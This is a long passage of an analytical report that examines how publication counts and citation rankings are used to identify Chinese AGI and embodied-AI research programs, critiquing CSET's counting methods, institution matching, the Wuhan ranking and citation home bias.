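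The companies that make the robots are missing from the top 25 because none of them published enough papers with the five search terms. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a MERICS report on the Chinese robotics industry, list AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech as the country's top producers of humanoid robots. They write that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, and cite a government estimate that some 150 Chinese companies are in the industry. Hannas and colleagues note that their table omits many companies with a few papers each. Small companies may together have contributed a fair number of papers, but a ranking by institution can't show their combined output.

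### New research and new names

On 5 March 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the government's annual work report, which mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time. The spike in papers came in the following quarter. Three months is very little time to start a project, finish it and publish the results, but long enough to add the term to the abstract of an unfinished paper.

They had reasons to do so. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, a major research funder, had asked for proposals that included work on embodied agents. After the premier's report, Chinese media counted about ten provinces and cities that had mentioned embodied intelligence or robots in their own work reports. By November eight leading universities were planning degree courses in the subject.

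The robots in the MERICS report show that the growth is more than a change of vocabulary, but they don't show how much of the increase in papers came from new research. Suppose Chinese scientists publish 1,000 papers a year on teaching robots to see and move. In one year 50 of the abstracts use the term "embodied AI", and two years later 200 do. A keyword search would show research on embodied AI quadrupling, even though the amount of research is the same.

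De Garis's project shows how names change. Its robot was supposed to recognize objects, obey spoken commands and learn from what it saw. A team proposing this today would very likely call it embodied AI, but the abstract of the 2009 report contains none of the five terms that CSET searched for in 2025.

The search can miss even current work. A white paper from a Chinese conference in March 2025, which Hannas and colleagues quote, divides embodied AI into 15 areas. Only four of the areas' Chinese names contain a search term. The others use 具身 ("embodied") with a different noun, as in 具身导航, "embodied navigation". Many papers on these subjects will also mention 具身智能 in the abstract, but the count will change if that habit becomes more or less common.

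The same uncertainty applies to the use of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Xiamen series stops more than a year before that, and the embodied AI series uses other terms, so neither shows how use of the phrase changed. Counting titles with the phrase in 2021 and 2024 would show how far it had spread, but not how many researchers had changed their research.

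To find that out, an analyst could take a random sample of recent papers that use the term and look up what the same people published a few years earlier. A group that was already training robot arms to grasp objects in 2021 has probably only renamed its work. If a group was working on medical images then, or its laboratory didn't exist yet, the research is more likely to be new. The analyst could also use a language model to apply one written definition, like the kind suggested earlier for finding AGI papers, to the papers from every year. If the number of papers that fit the definition grows much more slowly than the number that use the term, much of the apparent growth is a change of name.

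A change of name may still be useful to a warning system. If the government funds research on embodied intelligence, groups that adopt the term may get more money and hire more people. The papers would then show an interest in state funding first, and any growth in the research would come later.

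## Ranking institutions by number of papers

To rank institutions by number of papers, an analyst has to read the addresses that authors give, decide which addresses belong to the same institution, and credit each institution for its papers. The analyst's choices in these steps can move an institution several places in the ranking.

CSET did most of this by hand for its 2023 study. It noted up to two affiliations for each author it recorded, or three if any were foreign, which came to 2,943 affiliations for 850 papers. Many were repeats, and some were different names for the same institution. Merging these left 370 Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones.

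### Sharing out the credit

Under full counting, every institution on a paper gets one whole credit, no matter how many others are on it:

full count = number of papers that name the institution

A paper from four institutions adds four credits to the table, so the credits add up to more than the number of papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes this as a frequent criticism and reports that most studies comparing the two methods prefer fractional counting, in which each paper is worth exactly one credit. The simplest version divides that credit equally among the institutions:

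credit from one paper = 1 ÷ M

Here M is the number of institutions on the paper. Another version gives every author an equal share, and an author with several affiliations splits that share among them:

credit from one paper = (sum of 1/k over the institution's authors) ÷ N

N is the number of authors on the paper, and k is the number of institutions each author lists. In either version, an institution's fractional count is the sum of its credits from all its papers.

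A real paper shows how much the rule matters. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *BrainCog*, present software for building brain-inspired AI out of simulated nerve cells. All 19 authors work at CASIA, the automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). Nine of them list only CASIA, and another nine also list UCAS, the academy's university. The lead author, Zeng Yi, lists both and a CAS brain-science center in Shanghai. Counting by author gives:

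- CASIA: (9 × 1 + 9 × 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 19 = 0.73
- UCAS: (9 × 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 19 = 0.25
- Shanghai center: 1/3 ÷ 19 = 0.02

| Rule | CASIA | UCAS | Shanghai center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1 |
| CSET's 2023 rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last row applies CSET's rules for recording authors to this paper. CSET would have recorded Zeng as first author, Zhao Dongcheng as an equal contributor and Bi Weida as last author, and would have included only Zeng's first two affiliations. UCAS, the second of these, would get a full credit from Zeng alone, although nine other authors also list it.

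In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, Waltman and van Eck (2015) generally prefer to count by author or by address. They argue that if nine authors come from one institution and one from another, the first institution probably did much more of the work, so splitting credit equally would be misleading. They also point out that equal splits require the analyst to clean up the name of every institution on every paper, including institutions that will never appear in the ranking, because each one affects the size of the others' shares.

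Other rules fall between fractional and full counting. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) analyzes one that raises the institution's share of the authors to the power 1/k, where k is now a number the analyst chooses. If four of seven authors come from one institution, it gets 4/7, or about 0.57, when k is 1, and about 0.76 when k is 2. As k grows, the credit approaches 1, which is full counting.

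Full counting suits a warning system, because even one author on a paper means someone at the institution knows the subject. It is less suitable for comparing how much work institutions do, especially where scientists hold several posts. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) describes a university with four researchers, a college with three and a research institute with two. If each researcher publishes one paper, the institute comes last. But if two of the university's researchers also list the institute, the institute's count rises to four and it overtakes the college, though nobody has done more research. Rankings like this could encourage institutions to offer affiliations to productive people who mainly work elsewhere.

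According to *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018), Chinese databases give every co-author full credit for a paper. This practice is usual in China and tends to produce large totals.

### Which institution is it?

*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) has 16 authors from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peking University, CASIA and Tsinghua University. Some of them give an address that lists, in order, a laboratory for membrane biology, an institute of molecular medicine, the Peking-Tsinghua Center for Life Sciences, a college of "future technology" and Peking University. An analyst could reasonably file that address under any of the five names. Software that searches for the word "Tsinghua" would also credit Tsinghua University. That would be harmless here, since other authors do work at Tsinghua,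 but on another paper it could credit the university when none of the authors work there.

The top-ranked institution can depend on whether the analyst groups addresses by whole institution or by unit. CSET's 2023 table puts Peking University first with 153 papers and lists three units of the Chinese Academy of Sciences separately, CASIA (152), UCAS (104) and the Institute of Computing Technology (36). If CSET had counted the academy as one institution, the academy would almost certainly have ranked first, because it needed only two papers from its other units that didn't also name CASIA. Peking University would fall in the ranking if CSET listed its schools separately.

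Some English names are also ambiguous. The "Suzhou University" in sixth place in the table is presumably 苏州大学, a large university near Shanghai whose English name is Soochow University. A smaller institution in Anhui province, 宿州学院, uses the name Suzhou University, and Taipei has another Soochow University, but all three have different names in Chinese.

People's names lose even more information when authors write them in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. According to CSET, Mandarin has about 1,280 different syllables counting tones, but printed pinyin normally omits the tones, which cuts the number to about a third. Many of the roughly 7,000 commonly used characters therefore share a spelling. Some journals also shorten names, so Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, may appear as "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. This is why CSET couldn't match 30 percent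 of first authors on English-language papers to names in characters, even though one of the study's authors had written a book on the problem.

She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, took 65,241 physics papers from CNKI and converted the author names from Chinese characters to pinyin. The number of different names fell from 81,177 to 68,601, a drop of 15 percent. The researchers then wrote software to work out which papers belonged to the same person. It treats two authors with the same name as one person if they share a co-author or an affiliation, if their papers are very similar, or if one cites the other.

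On 80 hand-checked pairs of names, the software never merged two different people when it worked from Chinese characters. With pinyin, about 5 percent of its merges were wrong. In both scripts it missed about a fifth of the pairs that were the same person. Eighty pairs is a small test, and the papers came from only 20 journals in one field. A database covering all of science has many more people with the same name, so errors there are probably more common. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a profile for "Xiaohong Chen" in the open database OpenAlex that lists 19,030 publications.

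Confusion over scientists' names can affect a ranking of institutions, even though the affiliation is on the paper, because CSET found many of its papers by searching for other work by particular scientists. A search for a common name can bring in papers by somebody else at another institution, and failing to recognize a scientist's name in pinyin can leave papers out.

Automatically compiled records can omit or miscount institutions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, checked OpenAlex, now one of the sources for CSET's merged corpus, against a Chinese database. OpenAlex had identified and linked institutions for only 44 percent of about 1.5 million articles from leading Chinese journals. Among the articles that could be matched to Chinese records and had any institutions in OpenAlex, only 59 percent had the right number. Many records also listed only the first author,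 so a ranking based on them would give little or no credit to the other authors' institutions, even if the analyst meant to use full counting.

Paper counts for companies can contain similar errors. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a ranking of companies by their research, found that OpenAlex had systematically labeled the Chinese company SenseTime as "Group Sense". OpenAlex had also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous paper on image recognition, because one of its authors had since moved there, although the original paper had no company affiliations.

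### The 2023 table

CSET published the 12 Chinese institutions with the most papers in its collection. The cities here are an addition.

| Institution | City | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Beijing | 153 |
| CAS Institute of Automation (CASIA) | Beijing | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | Beijing | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) | Beijing | 104 |
| Zhejiang University | Hangzhou | 61 |
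| Suzhou University | Suzhou | 45 |
| Nanjing University | Nanjing | 41 |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | Xi'an | 40 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Beijing | 39 |
| Dalian University of Technology | Dalian | 38 |
| CAS Institute of Computing Technology | Beijing | 36 |
| Beijing University of Technology | Beijing | 35 |

The top four institutions lead by enough papers that a fair number of mistakes would not change which ones they are. The order within the top three is less certain, because a single misread address could have produced a tie between Peking University and CASIA. Ten papers separate sixth place from twelfth.

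Ranking by total papers also favors large institutions over those most committed to AGI. BIGAI is the only institution on the list that exists to build AGI, yet it ranks ninth. It opened in 2020, so it existed for only about half of the five years the collection covers, and it is much smaller than a university like Zhejiang, which does research in nearly every field. BIGAI's 39 papers are probably more relevant to identifying AGI programs than Zhejiang's 61.

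The source line under the table lists only CNKI's Chinese journal articles, although the collection also has papers in English. The label may just be careless. If it is accurate, the table leaves out the English papers, and its figures can't be meaningfully compared with the total of 850.

### Do five institutions have 70 percent of the papers?

CSET says that five Beijing institutions "account for 587, or 70 percent," of the papers in its collection. The 587 is the sum of the counts for Peking University, CASIA, Tsinghua, UCAS and BIGAI, and it is 69 percent of the collection's 850 papers.

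The percentage would be right only if no paper named more than one of the five institutions, but joint papers are common among them. The paper by Chen and colleagues would count three times, and *BrainCog* twice. Two of the most prolific authors in the collection also held posts at more than one institution. Xu Bo was director of CASIA and dean of UCAS's AI school, and Yang Yaodong worked at BIGAI and Peking University. CSET says that BIGAI is closely integrated with AGI research at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and gives this as a reason to take the concentration in Beijing seriously. It is also a reason not to add the counts together.

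CSET doesn't give the number of distinct papers from the five institutions, but its averages show that many papers must be credited to more than one institution. The 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, or about 1,443 credits for 850 papers, which is an average of 1.7 Chinese institutions per paper.

Limits on the five institutions' true share can be inferred from the published numbers, though CSET doesn't report these limits. The five have at most 587 distinct papers, or 69 percent of the collection, if no two of them ever wrote a paper together. They have at least 153, or 18 percent, because Peking University alone has that many, but the total would be that low only if every paper from the other four also named Peking University.

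The true figure is surely between these extremes. If all of UCAS's papers also named CASIA, and all of BIGAI's also named Peking University or Tsinghua, the five would have at most 444 papers, or 52 percent. Any joint papers among Peking, Tsinghua and CASIA would lower that further. Another way to correct the figure is to divide the five institutions' 587 credits by the total of about 1,443, which gives 41 percent. Both numbers then count credits, though the result isn't the share of papers with at least one author from the five.

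Even 41 percent is a lot for five institutions out of 370, and two more of the top 12 are in Beijing. CSET's extra searches for known scientists probably raised that figure somewhat. UCAS also has students at academy institutes in other cities, so some of its papers may come from outside Beijing. Still, CSET's broader conclusion that Beijing has the greatest concentration of this research is very likely correct. Only the 70 percent figure is unsupported, and CSET could replace it by counting the papers in its spreadsheet that list at least one of the five institutions.

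### The Wuhan surprise

When Hannas and colleagues ranked organizations by the number of all their AI articles in CNKI's journals, they were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management in second place for 2020. They thought the school should have turned up in their earlier research, and took its rank as one of several signs that they had overlooked Wuhan's rise as an AI center.

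The ranking also has figures for 2015, and these suggest a different reading.

| | Rank in 2015 | Papers in 2015 | Rank in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1 | 1,037 | 2 | 1,249 | +20% |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 42 | 345 | 17 | 632 | +83% |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 25 | 459 | 20 | 595 | +30% |
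| All 20 organizations in the table | | 10,866 | | 15,948 | +47% |

The school was already first in 2015. Its output then grew less than half as fast as the combined output of the 20 organizations, and it fell to second place. Whatever its papers were about, they don't show that Wuhan was rising. The same ranking five years earlier would have been even more surprising.

Wuhan University of Technology rose from 42nd to 17th, but it started from a low base, and Renmin University in Beijing rose further, from 80th to seventh. The three Wuhan organizations together had 17 percent of the table's papers in 2015 and 16 percent in 2020. The lack of growth in Wuhan's share is more meaningful because the table favors organizations that had recently grown.

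It is also unclear what the school's "AI papers" were about. Since the school is best known for library and information science, its researchers might well use machine learning to sort documents, analyze reviews or study citation patterns. Zhang and colleagues' study of how well a database covers Chinese journals has four authors, two of whom work at this school. Research of this kind has little to do with AGI.

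The 2020 figure of 1,249 is more than three articles a day, all on AI and all in Chinese journals, which seems like a lot for one school. The figure may include papers from the rest of Wuhan University. The table lists some whole universities, such as Zhejiang and Renmin, and some single schools, such as Sichuan University's College of Computer Science and Peking University's School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science. It has no entry for Wuhan University, Peking University or Sichuan University as a whole.

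The software may have merged all the addresses from Wuhan University and labeled the group with the name of one school. Or authors at Zhejiang may have more often given only the university's name, while those at Wuhan named their school. The table doesn't show which happened. If the label stands for the whole university, a high count is much less surprising, because it would include papers by computer scientists, engineers and doctors. If it stands for one school, comparing it with all of Zhejiang University is unfair to the school.

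The third line in the table also looks odd. It lists 1,132 papers under the "Tsinghua University Institute of Automation". Tsinghua has a Department of Automation, while the well-known Institute of Automation is CASIA, which isn't in the top 20. The name could just be a loose translation, and CASIA may be missing because its scientists publish mostly in English or under the name of UCAS, which ranks first. But someone should check the original addresses before drawing any conclusion from that line. Anyone with access to CNKI could also settle the Wuhan question by reading the addresses and titles of 100 of the 1,249 papers.

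### Evidence from outside the journals

Hannas and colleagues had also missed signs other than publication counts, and most of these are better evidence. The weakest comes from research grants. In 2020 they had compiled a partial list of awards by the National Natural Science Foundation for work linking AI and the brain. The 69 ordinary grants for 2018 averaged about $118,000. Luo Qingming, then at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, had a single grant of $10.2 million, more than those 69 combined, and his colleague Li Pengcheng had one of $2.8 million. Hannas and colleagues left both out of their totals as outliers and only later wondered whether they were significant. The two grants show that Wuhan was strong in brain research, but they are weak evidence about its AI work, because the money was for mapping and imaging brains and Luo has since moved to Hainan.

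Other signs related more directly to AGI. Liu Kai, a professor in Wuhan, had sponsored annual Chinese conferences on the subject since 2016. In May 2021 the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center opened, and that month CASIA, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" in the city. Two months later CASIA announced Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles images, text and sound and runs on Huawei's technology at the Wuhan center. The Chinese word for "general" leaves some doubt about how ambitious the platform was meant to be. Still, a computing center and a large model are more direct evidence of an effort to build advanced AI than a large number of journal articles.

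*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025), the team's later report on the city, describes two main groups there, both with roots in Beijing.

CASIA leads Wuhan AI Research, an institute that opened in December 2021 with plans for a staff of 200. It helped develop Zidong Taichu, which has reached version 3.0 and, according to its developers, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The computing center had quadrupled its original capacity by September 2024 and reportedly served about 300 companies.

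Peking University leads the other group, an AI institute set up in November 2022 with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. The institute is building what it calls a large-scale social simulator, a virtual society of AI agents meant to help officials predict the effects of their decisions. Zhu's group hopes that AI acting in realistic surroundings will learn from them and eventually become general. Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a test site for a system that the government may spread across the country.

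Much of this comes from local newspapers, official websites and the developers, and the people behind all three have reason to make the projects sound impressive. The buildings, computers and institutes are easy enough to verify, but it is much less certain that a social simulator will lead to AGI, or that it works as well as its developers say.

A ranking of institutions would likely miss both Wuhan institutes. They opened too late to have published much by the end of 2022, when CSET's 2023 collection stops. Their leaders also hold posts in Beijing. Wang Jinqiao, who directs Wuhan AI Research, is deputy chief engineer of CASIA and a professor at UCAS. If Wang lists those two affiliations first on a paper about work done in Wuhan, the paper would count under CSET's rules for two institutions in Beijing and none in Wuhan.

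An analyst could partly correct for this by recording every affiliation and counting papers by city as well as by institution. The 2025 report makes its case without paper counts and doesn't mention the School of Information Management.

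## Weighting papers by quality

A simple count gives a routine study the same credit as one that changes its field. Analysts usually address this by counting only the better papers, in practice the most cited ones or those in selective journals and at leading conferences. CSET used such tests in its 2023 scoring rule, but only to decide whose other work to look up, and its table of institutions gives every paper the same weight.

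Several organizations publish weighted rankings, and Chinese institutions do very well in most of them. These rankings measure research on AI in general, or even science in general, and none measures work toward AGI, so a widely cited paper on reading X-rays counts as much as one on machine reasoning.

### Highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, runs a Critical Technology Tracker that covers 74 technologies. For each technology, it takes the most-cited 10 percent of papers from a five-year period. It credits institutions by fractional counting, which splits each paper's credit equally among its authors (ASPI 2024).

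In the 2026 edition, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025, China published the most highly cited papers in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition. One of the three additions was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, where the United States had held a narrow lead. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, also reports a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, four of them in AI. ASPI uses this label when a country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. "Monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in citations, since anyone can read and use a published paper.

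The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks first in 30 of the technologies. Capital Brief reported that Tsinghua was the top university in an earlier edition of the tracker, ranking first in five technologies. The tracker counts the academy as a single institution, so the headline results don't show how much the automation institute, CASIA, contributes to the academy's rankings.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, covers only AI. It uses a text classifier to find English-language AI papers in OpenAlex. China had 17.8 percent of the papers from 2024 and 20.6 percent of the citations. But 39.3 percent of the papers had no known country. If those papers were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29 percent.

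The AI Index also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each.

| Year | Papers with US authors | Papers with Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Stanford and Google each had seven of the 2024 papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tencent had five each, Tsinghua and Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan had four each, and Baidu had three. By the square-root rule, a count of five is uncertain by about two, so these counts are too small to rank the institutions.

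The list includes two Chinese companies, while CSET's top 12 in 2023 had none. Still, highly cited papers may be becoming a worse guide to what companies are doing. Papers written by companies alone fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024.

### Selective journals and conferences

Springer Nature's Nature Index counts papers in selected journals. Its main measure, called Share, is also a fractional count. The index expanded to seven subject areas in June 2026 (Nature Index, 2026), but AI is not one of them. Yue and Guo (2026), in *World Insights*, report that the expansion added 17 journals and one set of conference proceedings in the applied sciences, and that Chinese institutions took the top 31 places in that subject.

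With all subjects combined, the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked first. Among universities, Zhejiang overtook Harvard for first place, and Ding, writing for Zhejiang's newsroom, lists Tsinghua third and Peking University sixth. These rankings may depend more on chemistry than on AI, since China had 53 percent of the world's Share in chemistry. The index also hardly covers conferences, where much of the leading work in machine learning appears.

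CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, is more relevant because it counts papers at leading computer science conferences. Ngo's *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* (2026) lists Tsinghua first in AI, Peking University second and Carnegie Mellon third. Eight days earlier, Peking University had announced in *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (2026) that it was first. Both may be right, because CSRankings uses "artificial intelligence" to name both a group of fields and one field within that group.

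Peking University names Yang Yaodong among its most productive authors, with 14 papers at leading conferences. Yang has also worked at BIGAI, so the university's high rank may partly reflect research connected with that institute.

The order of Chinese institutions changes a good deal from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Papers counted | Leading mainland Chinese institutions, in order |
|---|---|---|
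| CSET's 2023 table | AGI-related papers, unweighted | Peking, CASIA, Tsinghua, UCAS, Zhejiang |
| ASPI tracker | The most-cited 10 percent in 74 technologies | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua |
| AI Index | The 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking and Tencent (tied), then Tsinghua and Huazhong (tied) |
| Nature Index 2026 (universities) | Selected journals in all subjects | Zhejiang, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, University of Science and Technology of China, Peking |
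| CSRankings 2026, as Ngo reports it | Leading AI conferences | Tsinghua, Peking |

Tsinghua does well on every measure. Peking University ranks anywhere from first to fifth among these institutions, depending on what the analyst counts. BIGAI isn't among the leaders in any of the weighted rankings, so an analyst who relied on them would miss the institute most openly committed to AGI.

### Weighting AGI-related papers

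An analyst could instead start with a collection of AGI-related papers and count only the most cited. This would at least measure the right subject, but the counts would be very small. BIGAI had 39 papers in CSET's 2023 collection. If one in ten was highly cited, BIGAI would have about four, give or take two. Peking University would have about 15, give or take four, which is too imprecise to show whether it had more or fewer than CASIA.

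Citations also take years to build up, which is a problem for a warning system. The list of most-cited papers from 2024 will keep changing, and a new program has few citations however good it is.

Citation counts also favor popular topics, because more people work on them and can cite each other. *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin (财新网), describes an index report that found AI research in mainland China is unusually concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. This could raise China's citation totals without making its papers better. Weighting by citations would also count against an institute like BIGAI that chose not to follow the main trend toward very large language models.

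### Citations from home

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, tested whether scientists cite their own country's work more than they should. They traced about 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 fields.

Chinese papers got 57.2 percent of their citations from China, while American papers got 37.1 percent of theirs from the United States. Large countries would have high figures even without any bias, because they have more scientists to do the citing. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the share one would expect if citations depended only on size:

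home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

China had about 14.9 percent of the papers, so its home bias was 57.2 − 14.9, or 42.3 percentage points. Iran and India came next with 23.2 each, and the United States had 15.9. China's home bias was already 28.5 at the start of the period and kept rising. China had the highest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields.

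They then reduced each country's home citations to the expected level and left the foreign ones alone, which works out to

adjusted citations = total citations × (1 − home bias)

with the bias written as a fraction. China's 16.9 million citations shrink to about 9.8 million, and it falls from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The adjustment treats the extra home citations as undeserved, and Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that they are. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. The researchers suggest that Chinese scientists may cite colleagues and powerful figures to win favor, but didn't test that explanation.

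Part of the gap could also come from foreigners citing Chinese work too little. In an earlier study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), Qiu and the same two colleagues controlled for quality and found that Chinese papers got 28 percent fewer citations from American researchers than papers from other countries did.

Of every 1,000 citations to Chinese papers, 572 come from China and 428 from abroad. If every foreign country neglects Chinese papers to the same degree in every field, then without that neglect there would have been about 594 citations from abroad, and the home share would have been 49 percent instead of 57. China's home bias would then be about 34 points, still far above any other country's. So neglect abroad could plausibly explain some of the bias but probably not most of it.

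Home bias matters a lot for comparing China with the United States, but less for comparing Chinese institutions with each other, because discounting all their home citations equally would leave their order unchanged. The order would change only if some institutions depend more on home citations than others. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work on nanotechnology that found Chinese scientists are especially likely to cite people at their own institution. If AI researchers do the same, citation rankings will favor very large institutions such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

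### The rise in quality

Chinese research has still improved. China's fourth place is based on citations to 22 years of papers, and for much of that time it published few papers in leading journals. Its share of the articles in the 461 journals rose from 1.1 percent to 25.8 percent overall, and from 2.4 percent to 42.5 percent in computer science.

These shares depend on which papers journals accepted, so home bias affects them less than it affects citation totals. It may still have some effect, because Qiu and colleagues chose the journals partly by how often people cite them, and Chinese citations could have pushed a few onto the list. That can hardly explain a nearly eighteenfold increase in share.

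The AI Index also shows an improvement, with the Chinese count in the top 100 rising from 33 to 41 in three years. Chinese departments also do well in CSRankings, which doesn't use citations. The evidence for a large rise in quality is strong, but it doesn't help much to identify which institutions want to build AGI.

### Bonuses and paper mills

For years many Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals. A paper in *Nature* or *Science* could earn its authors tens of thousands of dollars. These rewards encouraged researchers to publish more, and sometimes to split one result into several papers.

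In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop rewarding people for the number of papers they published and to judge them on a few representative works. The science ministry also wanted at least a third of those works to come from Chinese journals. The reform fell in the middle of the period that CSET's 2023 collection covers. A scientist who moved some work from foreign journals to Chinese ones could seem less productive in a database that covers Chinese journals poorly.

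Paper counts still seem to affect careers. China Science Daily's *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (2026) describes an appeal for "slow research" that asked university teachers not to rely on the number of papers when they admit graduate students, which suggests that some still do.

Pressure to publish also leads some researchers to use paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on an author list. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, many of them by authors in China. It also closed several journals that paper mills had badly compromised, including *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*. A search for brain-inspired AI could easily have picked up papers from that journal.

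Quality weights help reduce the effect of fake papers, which rarely get into the best journals or conferences. The weights are less reliable when they depend on citations, because paper mills can add citations to their customers' work. An analyst can also check a collection against public lists of retracted papers, which takes little effort and removes at least the known fakes. In 2023, CSET's experts read papers before including them and would probably have rejected most of the crude fakes.

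### Papers written with AI

Until recently even a poor paper took a good deal of work, so a count of papers was at least a rough measure of effort. AI is making that measure less reliable by reducing the work a paper takes.

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 12,000 submissions for 2025 and 20,000 for 2026. The 2027 conference received about 60,000, more than all the earlier ones combined, according to a post that Hiemstra (2026) shared. Submission numbers alone can't show how much of this growth is due to AI, but little else seems likely to have tripled them in a year.

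Submissions to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rose similarly. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), contained 1,665 papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions". This almost certainly means about 800 each, not 800 in total, because the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after increases of 50 and 66 percent at two other theory conferences. If so, submissions roughly doubled.

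Submissions doubled even though STOC had limited each author to five papers. STOC also required a video in which an author explains the work. According to its *Author Video Instructions*, it treats any paper without one by 16 November as withdrawn, so the number still under consideration may be lower.

These papers may still be counted. The STOC 2027 Call for Papers requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference deadline, and arXiv is one of the sources for CSET's merged corpus. A paper that STOC rejects can therefore add as much to an institution's unweighted total as one it accepts.

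Some of the new papers are plainly unfinished. Shah's *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026) lists 30 ICLR submissions and arXiv papers with blanks where results should be, or with notes marking the reported results as placeholders. Shah points out that this doesn't prove anyone used AI or meant to deceive. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that authors who submitted to the machine-learning journal TMLR couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol stood for.

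CSET's 2023 collection ends in 2022, so AI-written papers can hardly have affected it. CSET's count of embodied AI papers runs to September 2025, and AI-written papers could account for some of its growth. The problem will be more serious in future counts. If one university uses AI to write up every minor result and another doesn't, the first may seem to have a much larger program even if both do the same research.

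Conference reviewers can filter out some weak papers, but they use AI too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) describes an experiment at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to either a ban on AI or a policy that allowed limited help from it. Which policy applied made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted. But 22.5 percent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the experiment may understate AI's effect on reviewing.

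Better reviewing wouldn't fully restore the old connection between papers and effort. The STOC committee says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and some of the resulting papers may deserve a place at a top conference. A university with many such papers has access to a strong AI model but may not have the people and computing power to build one.

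## Checking the indicators against the organizations that built the models

If papers can reveal AGI programs, they should have pointed to at least some of the organizations that later built China's leading AI models. Two of the CSET studies are old enough to test this way. The 2022 study lists organizations that seemed to be pursuing general AI, and the 2023 study ranks institutions by their number of AGI-related papers. CSET didn't design either study to predict who would build the best models, so omitting a company isn't necessarily a mistake.

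### The 2022 list

Hannas and colleagues described ten organizations for each of three routes to general AI. The automation institute CASIA appears twice, so the list has 29 different organizations.

| Route | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, JD.com, Horizon Robotics, Pengcheng Laboratory, BIGAI, CASIA, Bohai University |
| Brain-inspired AI | BAAI and nine brain-research centers, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai |
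| Brain-computer interfaces and brain-like chips | Two Tsinghua laboratories, five centers at other universities, the company NeuraMatrix, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, CASIA |

They used four criteria: professional status, accomplishments, published research, and declarations of intent on Chinese websites they considered reliable. They set no minimum number of papers. They left out the Chinese laboratories of foreign companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and said the list was not exhaustive.

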